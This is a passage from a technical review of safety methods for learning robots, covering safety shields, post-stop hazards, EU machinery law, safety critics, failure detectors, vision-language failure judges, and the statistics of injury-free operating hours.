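All of this applies to quasi-static scenes, in which objects may appear or change place but stay still while the robot acts. If a box appears on the table, X-Safe avoids it once the cameras detect it. But X-Safe doesn't account for where a moving hand could be half a second later, whereas Thumm and Althoff's shield treats all the space the hand could reach as occupied. Beaudin and colleagues leave scenes with people to future work.

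X-Safe's backup, which moves the arm away from obstacles, could also cause trouble near people. Moving away worked much better than stopping, which cut success in the simulated task from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck. But moving away from a box may move the arm towards someone standing on the other side. X-Safe would be useful for protecting equipment during exploration, with a second shield that stops the arm for people.

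### Hazards that remain after a stop

Most of these methods treat a stationary robot as safe, which is a sensible default for an empty arm with its brakes on, but less so when the robot is holding something.

A knife held by a stopped robot can still cut someone who moves into it. The ISO draft gives a typical effective mass of 0.6 kilograms for a hand, so a hand moving at 1.6 m/s carries about 0.77 joules. That is twice the limit in the table above for an edged tool and a free hand, and a kitchen knife is presumably more dangerous than the edges in those tests. A robot that carries a blade should cover it, or turn it away from people before stopping. Otherwise it needs to keep people at a distance even when it isn't moving.

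Hot liquid keeps moving when the mug stops. If the robot brakes from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds, the deceleration is about 3.3 m/s², enough to tilt the liquid's surface by about 19 degrees. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the liquid rises almost 1.4 centimetres at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. Harder braking shortens the stopping distance but spills more. The robot should therefore limit its speed as soon as it picks up the mug, because if it waits until somebody walks in, it may not be able to stop in time without spilling.

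A load can fall after the arm has stopped, particularly if the stop cuts power to the gripper. A 2-kilogram box that falls one metre lands in less than half a second. It hits with about 20 joules of energy, 12 times the limit that Thumm and colleagues use for a blunt blow to the chest. The gripper should keep its grip when it loses power, although this could make things worse if it is holding someone's finger. An arm that stops while pressing a person against a table also needs a way to release them, by hand if necessary.

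A robot that balances may not be able to stop at all. For example, a humanoid falls if it loses power. A humanoid with a mass of 60 kilograms and a centre of gravity 0.9 metres above the floor has about 530 joules of potential energy. It would deliver only part of that to someone underneath, but even a hundredth would exceed the chest limit. Safer responses include stepping away, crouching, or going down in a controlled way, but these all require working software to keep controlling the robot's movement.

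*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a program that switches between a learned policy and a fallback controller known to reach a goal and stay there, such as keeping a pendulum upright. This is closer to what a balancing robot needs than a full stop. But the program guarantees only that the goal is reached. Malaniya and colleagues say it doesn't prevent safety violations on the way, and they tested it only in simulation. A humanoid would need a fallback that keeps it upright and also avoids the people around it.

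### Standards for different kinds of robot

International standards divide robots by use. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and the applications built around them, while ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants in the home. Meeting the factory standard doesn't make a laundry robot safe in someone's living room, because that standard can be written for trained staff and an assessed layout.

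Robots that have to balance fit badly into either, for the reason just given. In 2025 ISO was working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively control their stability.

### European law on machines that keep learning

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* still gave this date after the latest amendments in July 2026. IBF Solutions separately reported that industry representatives had asked for more time to meet some control system requirements because the technical standards would not be ready.

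The regulation has special rules for "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes through machine learning. Its list of high-risk products includes such systems when they ensure a safety function, with one entry for safety components sold separately and another for systems built into a machine. The law firm Baker McKenzie says that six categories of high-risk machinery require an assessment by an outside body, and that the entry for built-in systems applies only to the system itself. Nemko, a certification company, likewise says that manufacturers can't certify these products themselves.

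Whether these rules apply to a learning robot therefore depends mainly on which part performs the safety function. A learned network that decides when the arm must stop for a person probably falls under them, but a network that only folds shirts while a fixed shield does the stopping probably doesn't.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) supports this reading, though it defines the term for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only purposes such as automation or convenience don't count, even inside a regulated product. The definition gives developers a good reason to keep the shield separate from the policy, but it relies heavily on what the provider says the system is for. A policy that has learned to slow down near people may be the main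 thing protecting them, even if nobody describes it as a safety system.

The same regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery out of the direct reach of the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission still has to add the detailed requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's provisions on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Manufacturers of learning robots will therefore probably need better records of what went wrong than many of the research systems keep.

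Retraining after approval is the hardest case. Under the 2023 text of the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine, even a purely digital one, is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. The text also forbids changes to the settings or rules of safety functions, explicitly including changes during a learning phase, if they could lead to a hazardous situation.

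A manufacturer can plan for retraining in the original risk assessment, for example by showing that a fixed shield limits speed, force and distance whatever the policy does. New policy weights would probably not need a new assessment, as long as the robot stays within those limits and gets no new tools or tasks. This argument fails if the retrained network itself performs the safety function. When a policy updates as often as it did in the bit-insertion session, no outside body could assess each version before the arms started using it.

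## Which failures the methods need to see, and which are missing

Unlike a fixed safety shield, most learned methods need examples of something going wrong, but they don't all need the same kind.

| Type of method | Failures it needs | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Copying takeovers, as in HG-DAgger | Near-failures that prompt a takeover | A supervisor during practice |
| Reinforcement learning from outcomes, as in RECAP | Failed attempts with outcome labels | The robot's own practice |
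| Collective Experience Learning | Failed attempts with outcome labels, used only to search the successful ones | The fleet's own practice |
| Rule-based correction, as in AutoSERL | None | One successful demonstration |
| Learned resets, as in Leave No Trace | States the robot can't undo | Failed resets |
| Safety critics | Violations of a stated condition | Developers in advance, then practice |
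| Detectors trained on both outcomes | Failed attempts with outcome labels | Test runs that developers allow to fail |
| Detectors trained on successes | None | Successful runs |
| Safety shields | None | Sensors, and assumptions about speed |

Even methods that need no recorded failures depend on someone knowing what can go wrong. AutoSERL, for example, has rules only for the kinds of problems Liu and colleagues had seen in HIL-SERL.

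Most failures in the table, such as those in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, are failures at the task. A safety critic can learn about harm directly, provided someone can supply examples.

### Violations collected in advance

A safety critic is a learned estimate of the probability that an action will lead to a violation later. The violation can be any condition that developers can label, such as touching an obstacle. ThriftyDAgger's risk score is similar, but it estimates the probability of failing at the task.

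*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a critic to divide control between two policies. The task policy optimizes only for reward, and the recovery policy only for keeping the robot away from violations.

1. Before practice starts, the developers record examples of violations. The critic and the recovery policy train on them.
2. During practice, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk.
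3. If the estimate is at or below a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses a different one.
4. The critic and both policies keep learning from what happens.

The critic learns to satisfy

Q_risk(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

where cₜ is 1 if the state at step t is a violation and 0 otherwise, and E averages over what may happen next. An attempt ends as soon as there is a violation. The discount γ_risk makes a violation count for less the further away it is. If γ_risk is 0.8, a violation that is certain to happen in ten steps gives an estimate of about 0.11, and one that is five steps away gives about 0.33. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take over at five steps, which is half a second at ten actions a second. A lower threshold would give more warning but would also interrupt more harmless actions.

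When the recovery policy steps in, the task policy's training data still pair the action it proposed with what happened next. The task policy can then learn that some proposals lead to no progress on the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed its task.

They staged the violations. For the navigation tasks, they placed the robot in various spots and sent it towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where an arm had to pull one block from among others, they guided the gripper to the block and added random noise near it, so that it would probably knock something over. The critic learned from 20,000 recorded steps in that task, but still did well with 1,000. Performance dropped sharply without this earlier training, and much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped updating during practice.

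The hardware test used a da Vinci surgical robot, whose arms are delicate and expensive. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to move the tip of an instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red printed obstacles. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method three times and report that theirs achieved three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. In simulation, it achieved 2 to 20 times as many.

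Their measure of efficiency is

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

A robot with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 199 successes and 19 violations. This is a fair way to compare methods when a violation means bumping a plastic obstacle. If a violation meant hitting someone, the second robot would be clearly worse, and no number of completed tasks should make up for the ten extra collisions.

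In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had therefore usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't get the robot out of it, or took over too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor at that point. That could save a stuck robot, but it would be too slow to protect a person half a second from contact.

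### Staging failures by remote control

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a policy that has learned a task from demonstrations and is now improving through practice. The aim is to prevent failures that need a person to fix them, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Li, Lei and colleagues also point out that "recovery" is a slightly misleading word for these policies, which mostly act before a failure.

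Their safety critic uses a world model, as Sirius-Fleet does, to predict the next few steps if the task policy continues. It adds up the predicted violations, giving less weight to later ones:

C = Σ γ_riskⁱ · cᵢ

where cᵢ is the predicted violation i steps ahead. If C exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts.

The system uses three kinds of recording: successful attempts, recoveries from near-failures, and failures. For the real robot, a person produced all three by remote control, driving the arm into failures it seemed likely to run into by itself. Each kind took only 10 to 20 minutes per task to record, and nobody had to wait for accidents to get failure examples for the critic.

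In simulation, the method had 43.6% fewer failed episodes on average than the same training without the safety parts. When Li and colleagues replaced the world model with a critic like the one in *Recovery RL*, failures rose in all four tasks, by 92% in one where the robot had to knock a rolling ball into a goal. Failures also rose when they replaced the recovery policy with a planner that searched for safe actions, so the recorded recoveries seem to have helped. The full method still failed in about 880 to 3,400 episodes per task over a million steps of practice.

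A real Franka arm practised three tasks for 50 episodes each. Li and colleagues report 73.1% fewer failures than without the safety parts. They counted recorded steps that were failures, so one long failure could count many times, and the reduction in separate accidents may be larger or smaller. They also report that performance improved by an average of 11.3% from before practice to after it. By the same calculation, the ordinary method improved by about 15%, though it started lower and finished behind on two of the three tasks. The experiment is good evidence that preventing failures needn't stop a robot from learning, but weaker evidence that it helps the robot learn.

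The theoretical argument that it helps assumes that safe actions are, on average, also better for the task. This is reasonable if a failure breaks the object the robot is pushing, but less so around people, where the safe action is often to wait while the task makes no progress.

One of the tasks did involve a person, an operator who moved a decorative flower around as an obstacle while the arm had to push an object. The failures concerned the flower. The system updated its view of the scene about five times a second. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels about 32 centimetres between updates, so this set-up would be a poor basis for protecting the operator.

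Li and colleagues kept the recovery policy and the world model fixed during practice because, they explain, there was too little failure data to keep training the recovery policy safely. *Recovery RL* updated both of its safety parts, although its own tests suggest that these updates mattered less than the early examples. A fixed critic is also easier to test, but it has learned only from the failures its developers thought to stage, and the task policy keeps changing.

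*Recova* (2026) also has separate recovery controllers, and it develops them partly in a digital reconstruction of the scene. This avoids repeating the failure on the real robot, at least for objects that the reconstruction represents well.

### Detectors with and without failed attempts

A failure detector monitors a running policy and raises an alarm when the attempt seems to be going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for VLAs, trained on both successful and failed rollouts. A small network computes a failure score from the numbers that the VLA produces internally just before it outputs an action. This adds less than a millisecond of computation.

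A VLA's internal activations may look alike when it is failing, even in different tasks. If so, a failure detector trained on some tasks should also work on new ones. *SAFE* tested this by keeping some tasks out of the detector's training. The table averages the results across four combinations of VLA and simulator. Each figure is roughly the chance that the detector scores a failed rollout higher than a successful one, so guessing gives 50%.

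| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler network | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Distance from stored examples | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| logpZO | 79.7% | 71.0% |
| RND | 74.6% | 66.0% |

SAFE loses only a few points on new tasks, fewer than the other methods. The gap between SAFE and the simple method of comparing each situation with stored examples is only about four points, measured on three random splits of a small number of tasks. SAFE also did best on a real Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. It raised alarms, for example, after an object slipped out of the gripper or the policy froze.

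*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) argues that nobody can list every possible failure in advance, so its detector, FAIL-Detect, learns only what successful rollouts look like and raises an alarm when a rollout departs from them. In simulation, its balanced accuracy averaged about 76% when each version of the detector was at its best. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag. A developer who has to choose one version and one threshold beforehand would probably do somewhat worse.

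We can't compare that 76% directly with *SAFE*'s figures, because they measure different things on different tasks. The logpZO and RND rows use the two scores that worked best in FAIL-Detect, but *SAFE* refitted both with failed rollouts as well as successful ones, so those rows don't show how a detector that has seen only successes would do on a new task. Such a detector might do poorly, because a new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot is doing it well.

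*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes another kind of monitor that doesn't need to see failures. It checks whether the policy's successive plans agree where they overlap in time, on the theory that a failing policy's plans keep changing. A second check looks for attempts that have stopped making progress. A faster version of the first check, which used 10 sampled plans instead of 256, reached about 65% on new tasks in the *SAFE* experiments.

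Detectors that do learn from failures normally get one label for a whole failed attempt, and *SAFE* applies it to every step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li et al., 2026) argues that this mislabels everything the robot did correctly before the mistake. If a robot spends eight seconds picking up a carrot properly and two seconds missing the bowl, 80% of the steps have the wrong label.

Park and colleagues instead train the detector with labels that record whether an attempt failed but not when. They train it so that the highest score in a failed attempt is higher than the highest score in a successful one. They also treat the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure, and push the scores after it above the scores before it. This improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the best earlier detector of the same kind, and the alarms came close to the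 moments that people had marked as the start of the failure.

SAFE, FAIL-Detect and the method from Park and colleagues all set their alarm thresholds by applying conformal prediction to successful rollouts. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. With the false-alarm limit at 10%, at most about one successful rollout in ten should set off the alarm. Guaranteeing a limit on missed failures would require recordings of failures.

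Success-based thresholds also treat whatever happens in successful rollouts as acceptable. In the earlier cup example, where the arm hits a hand but finishes the job, SAFE would learn to give the rollout a low failure score, and FAIL-Detect would treat it as normal behaviour. Detecting harm therefore requires a second label, which someone can add only if they notice the contact.

### Can a vision-language model tell whether a robot failed?

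Labelling thousands of attempts by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text, to check whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on recordings of 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, labelled by the original researchers. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, and people had staged or generated most of the others.

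The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. The five models built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Two of them, including RoboFAC-7B, labelled almost everything a failure. RoboFAC-7B's perfect score on a set of recordings that contained only failures is therefore little evidence that it can tell failures from successes.

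Results depended mostly on the kind of visual evidence needed. The models did well when the answer was visible from where an object had moved, but poorly when it depended on whether two things were touching. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to classify the robot's attempt as a success, and longer reasoning didn't fix this. Cropping the video to the important area helped a little, raising the best model's average from 0.773 to 0.797.

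This may explain why the model in FIND matched human labels so well, since tasks such as opening a drawer obviously change the scene. *FailBench* didn't test a light blow to someone's arm, but this is presumably more like the hard cases, since it depends on contact and may leave everything looking the same.

The judge's errors also matter more as a policy improves. Suppose a robot succeeds in 950 of 1,000 attempts and the judge is right 77% of the time for successes and failures alike. It will label about 257 attempts as failures, of which only 38 or 39 are real failures. It will also label 11 or 12 failures as successes, and a method that copies successes will train on them.

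Navasardyan and colleagues tested models only on finished recordings, so their results don't show whether a model could predict a failure. Four of the sources also recorded forces or sound, which might help with judging contact, but the tests used only images and text.

### What a timely takeover hides

In the experiments on failure detectors, researchers let the policy fail so that they could record the failures. A supervisor of a robot near people has to prevent them. If the supervisor stops an arm 10 centimetres from someone's face, the log records the takeover but not whether the arm would have hit the person or turned away.

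Statisticians call this censoring. It also happens in medical studies when a patient leaves before the outcome is known. The usual corrections assume that leaving is unrelated to the patient's prospects, apart from what the records show. That assumption fails here, because supervisors take over when things look bad.

A log of 100 takeovers near people could look much the same whether 5 of them prevented a collision or 60 did. In the first case, the policy is fairly safe and the supervisor is cautious, while in the second the policy is dangerous.

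Censoring can also mislead a safety critic. If the supervisor always takes over before the arm touches anyone, cₜ is 0 at every step in the log, and the critic's equation trains it to assign no risk to moving towards a face. That estimate is correct only while the supervisor is there to intervene, because it measures the risk of the robot and supervisor together.

Counting every takeover as a violation avoids this mistake, but the critic then predicts when this particular supervisor will step in, whatever the reason.

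Waymo, the self-driving car company, had the same problem with its test drivers. For a 2020 report on 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, it simulated what would have happened if the drivers hadn't taken over. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts it reported, 18 actually happened and 29 happened only in simulation.

Developers of robot arms could do something similar by replaying each takeover in a simulator, with the policy left in control. They could also recreate the scene on the real robot with a dummy in the person's place. Both methods require the robot's state and the person's position at the moment of takeover, and the exact version of the policy. Neither is fully reliable, because no recording shows whether the person would have stepped back.

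### Why the newest failures are the rarest

Failures become rarer as training succeeds. The *SAFE* experiments left out one simulated task, picking up a drinks can, because the policy succeeded 98% of the time, which left few failures to study. At that rate, collecting 30 failures, as the researchers did for each real-robot task, would take about 1,500 attempts.

The failures that remain in the log come mostly from old versions of the policy. Suppose a team trains ten versions, runs each for 100 attempts, and records 20, 16, 13, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 failures, in order from first version to last. The log then contains 87 failures, but only two are from the last version, which is the one people will encounter.

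Old failures are still useful if the new version fails in the same ways, only less often. But a policy that has learned to move faster may also fail in new ways. For example, a robot that used to drop cups may now reach the table so quickly that it hits someone's hand. A detector trained on 85 old failures could miss that collision even if it detects dropped cups well.

Developers can produce more failures on purpose. In their simulations, Li and colleagues added random noise to the trained policy's actions so that it failed more often, in ways it might fail during practice. But they did this before practice began. To keep the examples current, a team would have to repeat this for each important new version of the policy, ideally in an empty room.

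### Substitutes for injuries

None of these methods for collecting failures works when the failure is harm to a person. Nobody may drive a robot into volunteers to collect a safety critic's 1,000 examples, and waiting for accidents is no better, so developers use substitutes.

Simulation can generate any number of collisions and is well suited to teaching a critic their geometry, for example that an arm swinging left will pass through the space where someone is standing. It reproduces human behavior much less reliably, so a critic trained in simulation could predict contact well when a person stands still but poorly when a person reaches past the gripper.

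Tests with dummies and force sensors, like the one Thumm and colleagues used, are the best available evidence of how hard a blow from a given movement would be. They can't show how often the robot will make that movement when a real person is there.

Generated failures are recordings that someone has altered, for instance by reversing part of a successful attempt. They are easy to make, but a detector can learn to recognise the alteration instead of the failure. This seems to have happened with Guardian, a failure detector tested in *FailBench*. Guardian scored 0.85, the highest of all 13 models, on altered recordings that its own developers had released. Its average over all sources was 0.63, and on one set of natural failures it did no better than guessing. Guardian's familiarity with the robot and camera view in its developers' recordings may explain part of this difference.

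Near misses involve real people and real movements, and they are much more common than injuries. A robot could record one whenever someone comes within a set distance of a moving arm, such as 10 centimetres, whether or not a supervisor reacts. These records would be the most useful substitute for injury data in training, since they include camera footage from just before the near miss. But nobody knows how many near misses correspond to one injury. Twenty near misses in 1,000 hours would correspond to about 0.4 injuries if the ratio is 50 to 1, but only 0.04 if it is 500 to 1. The ratio can also change with training, for example if a policy learns to pass people less often but faster.

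Injury records describe real harm, and Google DeepMind's 2025 ASIMOV benchmark draws on hospital injury reports. Its developers used AI models to turn these reports, along with images of real scenes, into situations for a robot's model to judge. A robot could use this knowledge to avoid leaving a glass at the edge of a table or a hot pan within a toddler's reach. But most of the injuries did not involve robots, and hospital reports contain no camera images or joint positions from the seconds before an injury, so a model could do very well on these questions and still fail to stop an arm in time.

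Each substitute covers a different part of the problem, so it makes sense to use several together. A team might use injury records to identify dangerous situations, build those situations in simulation, measure impacts on a dummy, and count near misses once the robot is in use. Even together, these methods don't measure how often people get hurt, which can only be learned from hours of real use.

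### What an injury-free 1,000 hours can show

If injuries happen independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P = e^(−λT)

Setting P to 0.05 gives λ = 3.0/T. So after 1,000 hours without an injury, the true rate could be as high as about 3 injuries per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. A robot working eight hours a day at that rate would injure someone about every six weeks. With one injury in the 1,000 hours, the limit would rise to about 4.7 per 1,000 hours.

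To show that the injury rate is below one per 100,000 hours, robots must run for about 300,000 hours without an injury. A fleet of 16 robots working eight hours a day would need more than six years. The 96-robot fleet would need to repeat its one-day run about 450 times.

This also assumes that the policy doesn't change. If a team splits 1,000 hours evenly across ten versions, each version has only 100 hours, and its limit is 3 injuries per 100 hours. Hours from earlier versions provide some evidence if the versions behave alike, but the team has to show that separately. For parts of the robot that stay the same, such as a shield, the team can combine evidence from all ten versions.

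Hours without anyone nearby shouldn't count either. If people are within the robot's reach only 5% of the time, 1,000 hours of operation include only 50 hours in which it could have hurt someone. The limit is then about 6 injuries per 100 hours of exposure. A robot that practised mostly at night could run for many hours without injuring anyone and still hurt people in a busy kitchen. Most of the studies in the earlier sections don't report how long people were within reach, so we can't calculate this limit for them.

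Rare problems are also easy to miss. A fault that injures someone once every 10,000 hours has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a 1,000-hour test. No single developer is likely to collect enough hours with one version to find it, so the obvious solution is for developers to pool their records.

### Reporting accidents with cars and robots

Makers of automated cars already have to do some of this. In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, including some in which nobody was hurt, and it publishes the reports. The reports don't include total miles driven, so crash rates can't be calculated from them alone. California has collected the miles driven by test cars and the number of times their drivers took over. These takeover counts are public, but they have the censoring problem described above,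 and companies have differed in which takeovers they count. Serious crashes can also lead to a full investigation, like the one after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe.

There doesn't appear to be an equivalent order for robots. US employers must report work-related deaths, amputations, eye losses and hospital admissions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, often crushing or cutting off fingers, and mobile robots caused 23, mostly breaking legs and feet.

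These reports are valuable because they record real injuries, but they are of limited use for learning robots. They cover only workers, so a house guest or a shopper would be missing. Employers write the short descriptions and have no reason to mention which policy was running or whether it was still in training. The reports also leave out minor injuries, near misses and the hours the robots worked. Hospital records can include bystanders, but only if someone writes down that a robot was involved.

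The European machinery requirements due by August 2028 should help somewhat, but they may not cover a policy that leaves safety to a separate shield. After an accident, a developer would want recordings from both the policy and the shield.

Researchers have made more progress in sharing data on ordinary failures. Navasardyan and colleagues looked at about 30 public collections of robot recordings and found 14 that suited their benchmark. All 14 show arms with simple grippers working on tabletops, and none include humanoids or mobile robots that handle objects. They also discuss a set of warehouse recordings, but it isn't public.
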